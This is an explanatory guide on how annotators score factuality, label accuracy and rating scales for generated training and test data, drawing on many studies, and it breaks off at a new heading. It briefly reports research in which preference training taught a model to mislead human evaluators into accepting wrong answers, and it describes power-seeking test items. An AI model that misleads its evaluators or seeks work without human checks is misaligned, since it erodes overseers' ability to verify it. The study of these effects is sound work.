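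A team can test whether factual errors affect its annotators' coherence scores. It takes texts that scored well for coherence, replaces a fact in each with a false one, consistently enough that the logic still holds, and gives the altered texts to annotators who have not seen the originals. If the coherence scores fall, the annotators are partly judging truth. Replacing everyday words with equivalent technical terms would test whether difficulty also affects the scores.

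## Scoring factuality

To run that test, a team needs to know which statements in a text are false. Annotators who score factuality have to work this out themselves, and the rubric has to specify what they should check the statements against.

### Truth, support and consistency

A factuality criterion may ask whether a text is true, whether a supplied source supports it, or whether it contradicts itself. Researchers usually call support by a source faithfulness. Suppose a model has to summarise a passage that contains a mistake: "Mount Everest, at 8,611 metres, is the highest mountain on Earth." That is the height of K2, and Everest is 8,849 metres high. Three possible summaries would score as follows:

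| Summary | True? | Supported by the passage? | Consistent with itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Everest, the highest mountain on Earth, rises to 8,611 metres." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Everest, the highest mountain on Earth, rises to 8,849 metres." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Everest is the highest mountain on Earth, but K2 is higher." | No | No | No |

The summary with the wrong height is good training data for a model that summarises documents, but bad for one that answers questions about mountains. If the rubric's only question is whether the text is "factually correct", annotators have to guess which purpose the team has in mind.

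Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked annotators the three questions separately. For factuality, annotators judged whether a response was incorrect "regardless of what the request said". Even so, they didn't fully separate the criteria. When some responses were shown next to a request that the model had never received, annotators reported more factual errors and contradictions in them, although the wrong request can't make a true statement false or a consistent text contradictory. This was probably because they had formed a bad impression of the whole response. A team could reduce this effect by having someone judge truth without seeing the request, at least for answers that make sense on their own.

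Faithfulness is often easier to check because the annotator has the source at hand. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (Shi, Wang et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to write instructions for finding software tools. Five experts judged that 5.9% of the instructions contained invented content about the tools or the user's query. This check can't reveal a mistake in a tool's own documentation. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro et al., 2026) similarly points out that a paper cited in a research report may support a claim and still be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

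### Items with nothing to check

Some statements in generated text describe invented things, so they are neither true nor factual errors in the usual sense. Examples include a complaint about cold soup in an invented restaurant review, the events in a story, and the premises of a word problem, such as a train that leaves Perth at nine o'clock. If the only scores are 0 and 1, most annotators will presumably choose 1 because they have found nothing wrong.

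Giving a factuality score of 1 to items with nothing to check can inflate the average. Suppose 40 of 50 sampled items have nothing to check and all receive a 1. If half of the other ten contain false statements and receive a 0, the average is still 0.90, although only 50% of the checkable items are correct.

The rubric should offer "not applicable" for invented details. The team must leave statements with this rating out of the average and report how many there were. Raters should apply the option to single statements, not whole texts, because invented texts often make claims about the real world. A review of an imaginary café "near the Louvre in London" includes a false statement, and a word problem may give the wrong number of metres in a mile. Invented details still need to be consistent, so a train in a word problem can't arrive before it leaves.

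Annotators also need rules for when to use the option. *AutoData* (2026) contains a usable set, although it was written for a language model that looks for errors in training documents. The rules treat dates, numbers, named entities, events and attributions as checkable, and exclude opinions, matters of style, vague generalisations, and statements that used to be true unless they are clearly wrong today. The prompt also limits the model to errors it is confident about, which will tend to make the error count too low.

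Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use two labels for sentences that a fact-checker should skip. "No verifiable claims" covers sentences such as opinions. "Cannot be disambiguated" covers sentences such as "They will update the policy next year" when the context doesn't show who "they" are. A rubric also needs an option for clear, checkable claims for which the annotator finds no adequate evidence, which Huang and colleagues call "inconclusive".

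Annotators need practice to agree on what is checkable. When Metropolitansky and Larson had three annotators decide which sentences contained factual claims, agreement on a measure similar to kappa was 0.44 in the first practice round. It rose to 0.72 after two practice rounds and discussion of the disagreements.

### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer usually makes many claims, some true and some false. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method that scores each claim separately, and most later methods build on it. Consider an invented item:

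- Instruction: "Write a short tribute to Marie Curie."
- Answer: "Marie Curie, the most inspiring scientist of all time, grew up in Warsaw. She married Pierre Curie, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911, and died in Paris."

An annotator would check it like this:

1. Split the text into single claims and replace the pronouns, so that each claim makes sense alone: Marie Curie grew up in Warsaw, Marie Curie married Pierre Curie, and so on.
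2. Set aside whatever nobody can check. "The most inspiring scientist of all time" is an opinion, which leaves five claims.
3. Look for evidence on each claim in the sources that the rubric allows.
4. Give each claim a verdict. Four are true, but Curie died in a sanatorium in the French Alps, so the claim about Paris is false.
5. Combine the verdicts. Four of five claims are correct, or 80%.

Min and colleagues applied the method to biographies of 183 people written by three systems. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split the biographies into claims, and annotators corrected the results. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A text's score is the share of all its claims that were supported, and a system's score is the average over its texts, excluding refusals. ChatGPT scored 58%. Checking one biography cost about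 $4, since a typical one contained 26 to 41 claims.

The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, whereas text with debatable or nuanced claims does not.

Their results also show why a rubric has to specify which claims count toward the total. Annotators marked irrelevant claims for removal, but the published scores can only be reproduced if these claims stay in the total and count as failures. Without them, ChatGPT would score about 65% instead of 58%, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with web search, about 85% instead of 71%.

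The label "not supported" was also too broad. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims with that label. Five were subjective, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one came from an inconsistency in Wikipedia. The remaining 20 counted as factual errors, but seven of those were counted mainly because Wikipedia didn't mention something it should have mentioned if true. One of the seven claims was about an actor's donations to charity, which Wikipedia could easily have omitted.

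### One verdict or a share of claims

Under a strict rule with one verdict per item, the Curie answer fails, just as it would if all five claims were false, so the verdict doesn't show how much is wrong. The share of correct claims does show this, and an editor can use the verdicts on individual claims to see which words to fix. Scoring each claim also fills the gap that Zhao and colleagues left between a text with several errors and an entirely accurate one.

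The share of correct claims doesn't show how errors are distributed across items. If 100 items contain five claims each and 20 of the 500 claims are false, 96% of the claims are correct. When those 20 claims are spread across 20 items, only 80% of the items are free of errors, but when they make up all the claims in four items, 96% are. A team that intends to delete faulty items needs to know how many there are, so it should report both the share of correct claims and the share of error-free items.

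A strict verdict also favours short texts. If each claim independently has a 96% chance of being correct, about 82% of items with five claims will be free of errors, but only 29% of items with 30 claims. Scoring the share of correct claims avoids this problem, but the result depends on how finely the annotator splits the text. For example, treating the years of the two Nobel Prizes as separate claims would give the Curie answer six out of seven, or 86%.

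A team that wants one verdict per item can use more than two categories. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva et al., 2026) sorts answers into eight classes by comparing them with a reference answer. One class is for correct answers with accurate additional detail, such as "Warsaw, and she later worked in Paris" when the question is where Marie Curie grew up. Another is for correct answers that also contain a false or unsupported claim, such as "Warsaw, and she later died in Paris". The scale ranks the answer with the false addition below one that is merely incomplete, which is sensible for training data because a model may learn the false addition.

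### Corrections to FActScore

Later methods search the web instead of relying only on Wikipedia and are more selective about which claims they check. SAFE rewrites vague references before it searches. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriScore's successor, VeriFastScore, uses a small trained model to extract and verify claims in roughly one pass. The problems these automatic methods address also affect human annotators.

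Splitting a text into short claims can remove context needed to check them. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulation. Reduced to "John Smith supports government regulations", the claim may look false to a checker who finds that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare. Metropolitansky and Larson also argue that there is no clear point at which to stop splitting, since "California implemented a plastic bag ban" contains the claim that California exists. To judge whether a claim has enough context, they ask whether adding the missing context would change the verdict.

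Longer claims keep the context, but a single wrong detail makes the whole claim fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) scores the core of a claim and its qualifiers separately. In "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", a wrong year would lose the claim one point out of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, *TriQua*'s scores differed from human scores by about 0.08 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, a small improvement on VeriScore's difference of about 0.09. Huang and colleagues instead judge whole sentences, partly because automatic splitting introduces errors, and fail a sentence if any part of it is wrong.

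Checking the claims in an answer also can't show what the answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, gave language models answers that contained only half of the reference answer. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them as incomplete when it went through the claims in the answer, but 87% when it went through the claims in the reference. Human annotators would probably have the same difficulty, because a list of an answer's claims doesn't include the missing ones. The rubric has to state whether an omission is an error, since that depends on the purpose of the data.

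Padding can also raise automatic scores. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tested five methods of training models to be more accurate. Removing claims irrelevant to the request lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers. Changing the evidence source or the model that gave the verdicts affected the results more than any training method did. Factuality percentages from two teams are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same evidence sources and rules for verdicts.

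### Errors that readers miss

All of this assumes that annotators notice false claims. Hosking and colleagues tested whether tone affects this. They had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make some of the responses cautious and others assertive. Crowd workers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. These are the percentages of responses marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

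| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages are consistent with 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 ordinary ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the true error rates may not differ much between styles. But the gap between crowd workers and researchers is too large to be due to chance for the ordinary and assertive responses. The researchers knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their judgements.

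Crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, at a median rate of over £13 an hour. At that rate, a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error, so few can have looked up every fact.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) found a similar problem with models trained on ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. Yet training on ChatGPT's answers had not improved the models' accuracy on factual questions. The models had learned to write confident, well-structured answers, and the raters apparently missed many of the errors. However, the raters were asked to choose the better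 answer, not to look for errors, so the result is weaker evidence about factuality rubrics than the experiment on tone.

Training a model on human preferences can make evaluators more likely to accept its wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave experienced readers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, with a bonus for correct judgements. The evaluators accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before preference training and 65.1% afterwards, although the model's accuracy barely improved.

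These experiments used models that are now long out of date. Huang and colleagues tested more recent systems, which search the web and write research reports. They had PhD-level specialists check reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four-fifths of these claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have misjudged between 24% and 49% of the errors. The result shows that expertise and access to sources are not enough for difficult claims. It doesn't show how far confident wording still misleads people, because Huang and colleagues did not vary the tone.

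Giving annotators evidence to review helped much more. In later rounds, AI agents challenged existing verdicts with reasons and sources, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. The agents also improved from round to round, so the gain reflects better evidence as well as an easier task for the specialists.

Giving annotators the source text doesn't guarantee that they will use it thoroughly. For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), crowd workers who had passed a qualification test checked summaries for statements that the source article didn't support. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) rechecked summaries from the same dataset, with a language model proposing possible errors and people accepting or rejecting them.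 It found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that the crowd workers had judged consistent.

Evaluators miss errors partly because they have too little time. Wen and colleagues gave them three minutes with passages of about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around 15 minutes to read. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography, which buys roughly 10 to 16 minutes of work at their wages. A rubric can make it harder to skip checks by requiring a source for every verdict. Planting known errors, as Huang and colleagues did, gives a rough estimate of how many errors evaluators still miss.

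### Leaving factuality out

Such checks are expensive, and some teams decide against them. Sun, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Rapidly Developing High-quality Instruction Data and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write 52,000 Japanese instruction items. They compared a sample of 100 with 100 items from an English dataset that others had translated by machine:

| Category | Written in Japanese | Translated |
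|---|---|---|
| High quality | 67 | 42 |
| Unnatural or incorrect language | 27 | 28 |
| Answer or instruction in the wrong form | 6 | 30 |

They chose not to check whether the answers were exactly right because, in their view, instruction data should teach a model to follow instructions rather than supply it with facts.

There is a good case for leaving factuality out of a rubric for instruction data. A model learns most of its facts in pretraining, from a far larger body of text, and Gudibande and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a broad set of ChatGPT's answers added no factual knowledge. Many instructions, such as requests to simplify a sentence, also have no factual answer to verify. Fluency and form may also be enough to show which of two ways of producing instructions is better.

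A model trains on the whole answer, including any false statements. Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 generated questions and answers about facts, and its accuracy on similar questions improved greatly. Instruction data can therefore change which facts a model gives when the questions are close enough to the training items, and wrong answers could presumably do so too. In a human evaluation by Sun and colleagues, their models got all three arithmetic questions wrong, whichever dataset the models had trained on. Sun and colleagues suggest that data quality matters less for arithmetic, but three questions are little evidence, and without checking the training answers they can't rule out that errors in them contributed.

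Their decision was reasonable for data meant to teach form, and they stated it openly. But "high quality" in their table doesn't mean correct, so anyone who reuses the data to train a question-answering system would first have to check the answers that depend on facts. A team could identify these in its sample by borrowing the first step of FLAME, one of the training methods that Amatya and colleagues tested, which sorts instructions by whether they require facts.

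## Scoring label accuracy

In an instruction item, the answer is the label, so checking its facts covers part of label accuracy. But a true answer is still a wrong label if it answers a different question, and many classification labels are not factual statements. The rubric has to define a correct label, and the team has to decide whether annotators see the label before they judge.

### What makes a label right

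| Kind of label | Example | When the label is right |
|---|---|---|
| Class | A tweet labelled "anger" | No other permitted category fits the text better. |
| Reference answer | A question with an answer | The answer is correct and addresses the question, even if other answers would do too. |
| Ordinal score | Two sentences with a similarity score of 4 out of 5 | The pair fits the anchor for 4. A label of 3 would be a smaller mistake than a label of 1. |
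| Preference | Two answers, one marked as better | Most of the people whose preferences matter would choose the same one. |

Asking whether a label matches the text is a weaker test than asking whether it is the best label. For the sentence about the late train, "sadness" is defensible but "anger" is better. An annotator who sees only "sadness" may well accept it, but one who chooses from the full list has to compare it with "anger".

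The accuracy of a preference label depends only on people's judgements. If 55% of users prefer one answer, a label favouring that answer is correct, but a different group of annotators could easily reverse it.

### Showing or hiding the label

A team can show annotators the label and ask whether it fits, as in Zhao and colleagues' rubric. Or it can hide the label, have annotators choose their own, and compare their choices with the hidden label.

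People tend to accept a label they have already seen. Accepting it takes less effort than finding a better one, and when several labels are defensible, the annotator may accept the one shown. Psychologists call the influence of a first suggestion "anchoring".

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured the effect of showing crowd workers labels suggested by GPT-4. The workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccination and the pandemic. Each excerpt could have several of 20 possible labels. Five workers read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw GPT-4's suggestions, while a control group saw none.

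When workers saw no suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed. When they saw suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The F1 score for the same set of GPT-4 labels, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and surplus labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers used the labels of workers who had seen plain text suggestions as the answer key.

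The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Workers without suggestions found 4 excerpts in which people based their vaccination decisions on data, while workers with text suggestions found 19. Workers also took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt with GPT-4's and 54 seconds without any, although part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

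The experiment shows that a model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on whether people saw its labels first. It doesn't show how many of the additional labels were wrong, because the task was subjective and some suggestions may have reminded workers of labels they had overlooked.

Suggested labels influence experts too. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. The results were more encouraging in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021), where students accepted about 70% of the suggested labels but corrected many wrong ones, and didn't become more trusting over time. Groups with suggestions were also more accurate. Even so, a team that wants to measure label accuracy should hide the labels from annotators where it can.

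Hiding the label is hard for long reference answers, because two good responses to the same prompt, such as a request for a tribute to Marie Curie, will rarely match. For a short problem, annotators can work out their own answer before they see the reference. For a preference, the team can hide which answer the generator marked as better and shuffle the answers.

If annotators have to see the label, accepting it should take as much work as rejecting it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowd workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against tables from company reports. Workers who had to enter the correct value with each rejection rejected fewer figures, including fewer wrong ones. A rubric could avoid this by requiring a short reason for every verdict.

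### Hidden labels in MiniCheck

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes generated data for training small models to judge whether a document supports a claim. The label is either "supported" or "unsupported", and the data comes in two sets:

- In the claim-first set, GPT-4 takes a claim written by a person and writes two sentences for each fact in it, so that the fact follows only from both together. It then writes a document that includes all the sentences, which should support the claim, and others that leave one out, which should not.
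- In the document-first set, GPT-4 summarises parts of a document written by a person. The pipeline then removes sentences from the document and checks automatically whether the remaining text still supports the facts in the summary.

Labels can be wrong in both sets, for instance when the remaining sentences still imply the missing fact. Three of the researchers therefore labelled 40 random items from each set without seeing the generated labels, taking about 100 seconds per item. They discussed each disagreement until they reached consensus, and used the final labels as ground truth.

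| Measure | Claim-first | Document-first |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa before discussion | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy of the generated labels | 80% | 78% |
| Average accuracy of the three annotators | 85% | 88% |

The annotators' own accuracy is a useful benchmark. An accuracy of 80% is only five percentage points below the 85% that a careful person reached working alone. The comparison slightly favours the annotators because they helped to set the final labels, so a mistake made by all three counted as correct.

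These figures also imply that the annotators' discussion overruled the majority on at least five of the 40 document-first items. A kappa of 0.70 means that the annotators split on at most 9 of those items. If the majority had always prevailed, at most 9 of the 120 votes would have been wrong, and the annotators' average accuracy would have been at least 92.5%. The published 88% corresponds to 14 or 15 wrong votes. The same calculation for the claim-first set shows that the discussion overruled the majority on at least four items, out of at most 14 disputed ones.

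A majority vote would thus have produced a different answer for at least 9 of the 80 items. The lone dissenters may have noticed something the other two missed, or they may have been more persuasive. A written reason for each changed vote would help distinguish these cases.

### Tie-breaks and ordinal labels

A third vote settles disagreements faster than discussion. In *FaMTEB*, Zinvandi, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to generate 19 Persian datasets for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that computers can compare. Two annotators labelled each sampled item, and a third determined the label if they disagreed. Zinvandi and colleagues don't state whether the generated labels were hidden from the annotators, but the annotators were asked to decide each item's true class.

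Label accuracy ranged from 76% to 100% across the 17 datasets with reported scores. Some of this variation probably comes from the choice of categories. For a speaker's tone in a chatbot conversation, accuracy was 94% when the options were formal, casual and childish, but between 79% and 89% when aggressive and "street-style" were also options. Casual and street-style speech are hard to separate, so even a good generator would probably score lower when both are included.

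The results for search data have a different weakness. Annotators judged pairs such as a question and its answer, and every pair was supposed to match, so anyone who approved all of them would have reported 100% accuracy. Hiding the label doesn't help if annotators can guess that it is always the same, so a team should mix in some mismatched pairs.

Two of the datasets have ordinal labels from 1 to 5, one for a user's satisfaction with a chatbot and one for the similarity of two sentences. If the correct label is 5, accuracy would count a 4 as just as wrong as a 1. Zinvandi and colleagues instead averaged the two annotators' scores and calculated the correlation between these averages and the generated scores, which was 0.90 for satisfaction and 0.91 for similarity.

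A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a constant error doesn't lower it. If the generated scores for four items are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the annotators give 1, 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is 1 even though every generated score is one point too high. Reporting the average difference between the scores as well would reveal the error.

### Wrong answer keys in model-written tests

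*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced an early large collection of generated test questions. One part, on risks from advanced AI, contains 24,500 multiple-choice questions about tendencies such as seeking power. People wrote about a third of these questions. Language models wrote the rest, and crowd workers spot-checked the model-written ones. The label marks the answer that reveals the tendency. For example, one question asks an AI whether it will ever be able to check its own code without human help, and the power-seeking answer is "Of course, let's start doing that today".

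*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 critique, reports that the model-written questions contain wrong answer keys, missing answer choices and hints about the expected answer. The human-written questions had faults too. A wrong key is particularly harmful in a test for power-seeking, because it counts a cautious answer as a sign of power-seeking.

The critique also found that Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions on that topic but 88% of the model-written ones. Randomly placed wrong keys can't explain this gap, since even reversing every key would turn 25% into 75%. Differences in subject matter probably explain much of it. When the critics used a stronger model to generate new questions and matched their topics to those of the human-written ones, the average gap between the two kinds of question shrank to 2 or 3 percentage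 points. Even a perfect check of the labels would therefore have missed the largest problem, that the two sets measured different things.

### Correcting for annotator error

Since annotators accept some wrong labels and reject some right ones, the share they accept is not the true label accuracy. If a team knows how often each mistake happens, it can correct for both. Let p be the true label accuracy, s the rate at which annotators accept correct labels, and f the rate at which they accept wrong ones. The share of labels they accept, q, is then:

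q = ps + (1 − p)f

Suppose that 80 of 100 labels are correct, and that annotators accept 95% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones:

| Labels | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 80 correct | 76 | 4 |
| 20 wrong | 8 | 12 |

The annotators report 84% label accuracy, but the true figure is 80%. Deleting the items they rejected would leave 84 items, 8 of them mislabeled.

Solving the equation for p gives:

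p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this is (0.84 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.80. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. It works only if annotators accept correct labels more often than wrong ones, because otherwise their verdicts aren't informative.

The uncorrected figure can also be too low. With the same s and f, annotators understate any true accuracy above about 89%, because so few labels are wrong that annotators reject more correct labels than they accept wrong ones. If 98% of the labels were correct, the annotators would report about 94%.

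Adding annotators doesn't necessarily make the estimate more accurate. If three people with these error rates judge independently and the majority decides, they accept over 99% of correct labels but also 35% of wrong ones. In the example, they would report 86% accuracy, which is further from the truth than a single annotator's 84%. If all three are anchored on the same visible label, their mistakes will tend to coincide, and the vote will catch even fewer errors.

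The formula also applies to hidden labels if "accepting" a label means that the annotator independently chose the same one. Suppose that there are two categories, that annotators are right 85% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. Then s is 0.85 and f is 0.15. If 80% of the generated labels are correct, annotators will match 71% of them. Checking hidden labels with a single annotator can therefore make a dataset look worse than it is, which is why MiniCheck's final discussion was important.

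A team can estimate s and f with planted items:

1. Collect items whose correct labels experts have already established.
2. Leave the correct label on some and put a wrong label on others.
3. Mix them into the normal work so that annotators can't recognise them.
4. Calculate the share of correct labels that annotators accept, which estimates s, and the share of wrong labels they accept, which estimates f.

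The planted errors have to be about as hard to notice as the generator's real ones. Beck and colleagues planted several kinds of error in their emissions figures, and the workers caught some far more often than others. The last column below shows what the correction would give if annotators accepted 84% of the labels in a dataset and 95% of the correct ones:

| Planted error | Wrong figures accepted | Corrected label accuracy |
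|---|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure, such as one with two digits confused | 18% | 86% |
| Figure from the wrong year or emissions category | 23% | 85% |
| Figure that breaks one of the task's definitions | 69% | 58% |

The same 84% could thus mean that 86% of the labels are correct, or only 58%. If the generator's real mistakes are confusing anger with sadness, planting "joy" on furious tweets would give a low f and make the labels look more accurate than they are. It is better to plant mistakes that experts found in a pilot batch from the same generator.

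Correct labels can also be harder to judge than they look. In one of Beck and colleagues' tables, the figure was right, but workers needed to know a technical distinction between two ways of counting emissions to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly. The planted items with correct labels should therefore include difficult ones too.

Even with suitable planted items, the correction magnifies chance errors because it divides by s − f. In the last row of the table, s − f is only 0.26, so a chance error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate changes the corrected accuracy by almost four points.

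### When careful people disagree

The correction assumes that every label is either right or wrong. Consider this invented item, with joy, optimism, sadness and anger as the permitted labels:

- Text: "Handed back the keys today after ten years in this flat. New city on Monday."
- Label: optimism

If two of five careful annotators label an item as optimism and three label it as sadness, one could treat the split as an error, as a sign that the item is ambiguous, or as information worth keeping.

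Treating disagreement as an error makes sense if an annotator has misread the text or the rubric. MiniCheck's annotators settled all their disagreements, and the minority sometimes prevailed, which suggests that some of the original votes were mistakes. A single agreed label also makes it easy to train a classifier and calculate its accuracy. But annotators can agree on a wrong label, especially if one of them is senior or stubborn.

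Some texts don't contain enough information to settle the label. One claim in MiniCheck says that a woman married James Ballard in Spean Bridge, a village in the Scottish Highlands, but the generated document only mentions the couple living there after the wedding. It is reasonable to guess that they married in the village, but careful readers can disagree about whether that counts as support. Neither label should count as a generator error, so a team could mark such items as ambiguous and then rewrite or remove them. If it removes too many, the model it trains will see few of the borderline cases that occur in real use. Annotators can also excuse plain mistakes by marking them as ambiguous.

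A team can guard against this by having annotators label the items first and explain the disagreements afterwards. In *MIRROR*, a benchmark that tests models' knowledge of their own abilities, Wang (2026) audited 420 items alone with the automated scores hidden. Wang then reviewed the disagreements and attributed 40 to software that had misread a model's answer, one to ambiguity and one to a genuinely wrong label. But having a single person explain the disagreements brings back the risk of anchoring, because that person can now see the automated scores. In a separate audit of 600 items, five people who worked without the scores were unanimous on only 85.5%, so ambiguity may be more common than one case in 420 suggests.

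The remaining option is to use the split, 60% sadness and 40% optimism, as the label. Schroeder and colleagues point out that differences between annotators can reflect differences in perspective, for example on what counts as hate speech. A majority label discards the minority's view, but a model trained on the split can learn which texts readers disagree about. Teams that want to keep this information have a further reason to hide the generated labels from annotators, because seeing suggested labels makes their answers more alike.

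A reliable estimate of the share of readers who would choose each label requires many annotators, though. Five annotators will split three to two in favor of the more popular label about 35% of the time if 60% of all readers would choose it, but also about 20% of the time if 80% would. The annotators' shares also count careless mistakes as if they were considered views.

The best way to handle disagreement depends on its cause, so annotators should label items independently and then discuss the ones they disagree on. If someone points out a word that others overlooked and those others change their minds, their original labels were errors. If the text lacks a necessary fact, the item is ambiguous. If everyone agrees on what the text says but still prefers different labels, the team should keep the differing labels. Preference data will often belong in this last group.

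The team should also report how many labels remain disputed. If 80 of 100 labels are clearly right, 8 are clearly wrong and 12 are disputed, label accuracy could be anywhere from 80%, if all the disputed labels count as wrong, to 92%, if they all count as right. Leaving them out gives 91%, which can mislead readers who don't know that 12 items were excluded.

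## Choosing a scale and combining the scores

Both the answer format and the rule for combining scores limit what a team can report later. If annotators can only answer yes or no, for example, they cannot record doubts about a label, so the team cannot count disputed labels.

### Six formats for one sentence

Suppose an annotator has to judge the fluency of "Train to Canberra two hour late again, and nobody at station would saying why". There are at least six ways to do it:

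| Format | What the annotator does | Possible result | Judgements for 100 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Decides whether the text is fluent | No | 100 |
| Three points | Chooses among three anchors | 2 | 100 |
| Five points | Chooses among five anchors | 2, 3 or 4, depending on the anchors | 100 |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the best and the worst of four texts | Worst of the four | 200, if each text appears in eight sets |
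| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two texts | Loses to the corrected sentence | 4,950, if every text meets every other |
| Error spans | Marks each error and names its type | "two hour", "would saying" and three missing words | 100, but each takes much longer |

A yes-or-no rating is quick and suits yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to keep an item. But it doesn't show how bad a rejected text is, so the team can't tell whether to edit it or throw it away. Annotators may also set the threshold in different places. One might reject a sentence for its grammar, while another accepts it because the meaning is clear. Scales with three or five points show degrees of quality and take little extra effort, if annotators can tell neighbouring points apart.

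The best format depends partly on the criterion. In *HEDS 3.0*, a standard form for describing human evaluations, Belz and Thomson (2024) point out that a text is perfectly grammatical when it has no grammatical errors. They say one can only judge which of two texts is more fluent, because even a text without any faults might still flow better. This helps to explain the ceiling effect, because a top anchor such as "free of errors" treats fluency as if it were grammaticality.

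Comparisons avoid this ceiling. In best-worst scaling, two choices settle most of the order within a set. If an annotator picks A as the best and D as the worst of A, B, C and D, only the order of B and C remains unknown, so the team has five of the six possible pairwise results. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) gives the usual formula for a text's score:

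score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / number of sets containing the text

A text judged best in three of its eight sets and worst in one would score 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) describes 718 such comparisons of how intense a model's praise is, which, like naturalness, has no obvious unit.

Pairwise choice is simpler for the annotator, but the number of judgements grows quickly. Comparing all pairs of n texts takes n(n − 1)/2 judgements per annotator (*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, 2025). Ranking small groups can reduce this number, since a ranking of ten texts implies 45 pairwise results. A team can also compare only some of the pairs and estimate the scores with a Bradley-Terry model, as in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025). In this model, each text i has a strength sᵢ and beats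 text j with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ), so a text with strength 3 would beat one with strength 1 three times out of four.

Comparisons only rank texts against each other, so they can't show whether any of them is good enough. A comparison-based score of 0.25 means something different in a batch of excellent texts than in a batch of poor ones. Comparisons work well for choosing between two prompts or generators, but not for estimating how many labels are correct. It is also unclear how much more reliable they are than scores for single texts. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) notes a lack of systematic research on this question.

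Error spans are the most useful format for repairs, because they show where each fault is. In *Large Language Models as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers and language models mark errors in generated weather forecasts, product descriptions and football reports. The work takes skill, and the researchers selected only 50 of the 230 crowd workers who took their qualification test. In a manual review, about half of the models' annotations were completely correct, and the selected crowd workers did about as well.

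Agreement on spans is also harder to measure. If one annotator marks "saying" and another marks "would saying", the overlap covers all of the first span and half of the second. Kasner and colleagues give partial credit for such overlaps, in this case 0.67 out of 1. They need a separate rule for texts in which an annotator found no errors. Spans are also poorly suited to omissions, since there are no wrong words to mark when a recipe leaves out the oven temperature.

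### Anchors, midpoints and unequal steps

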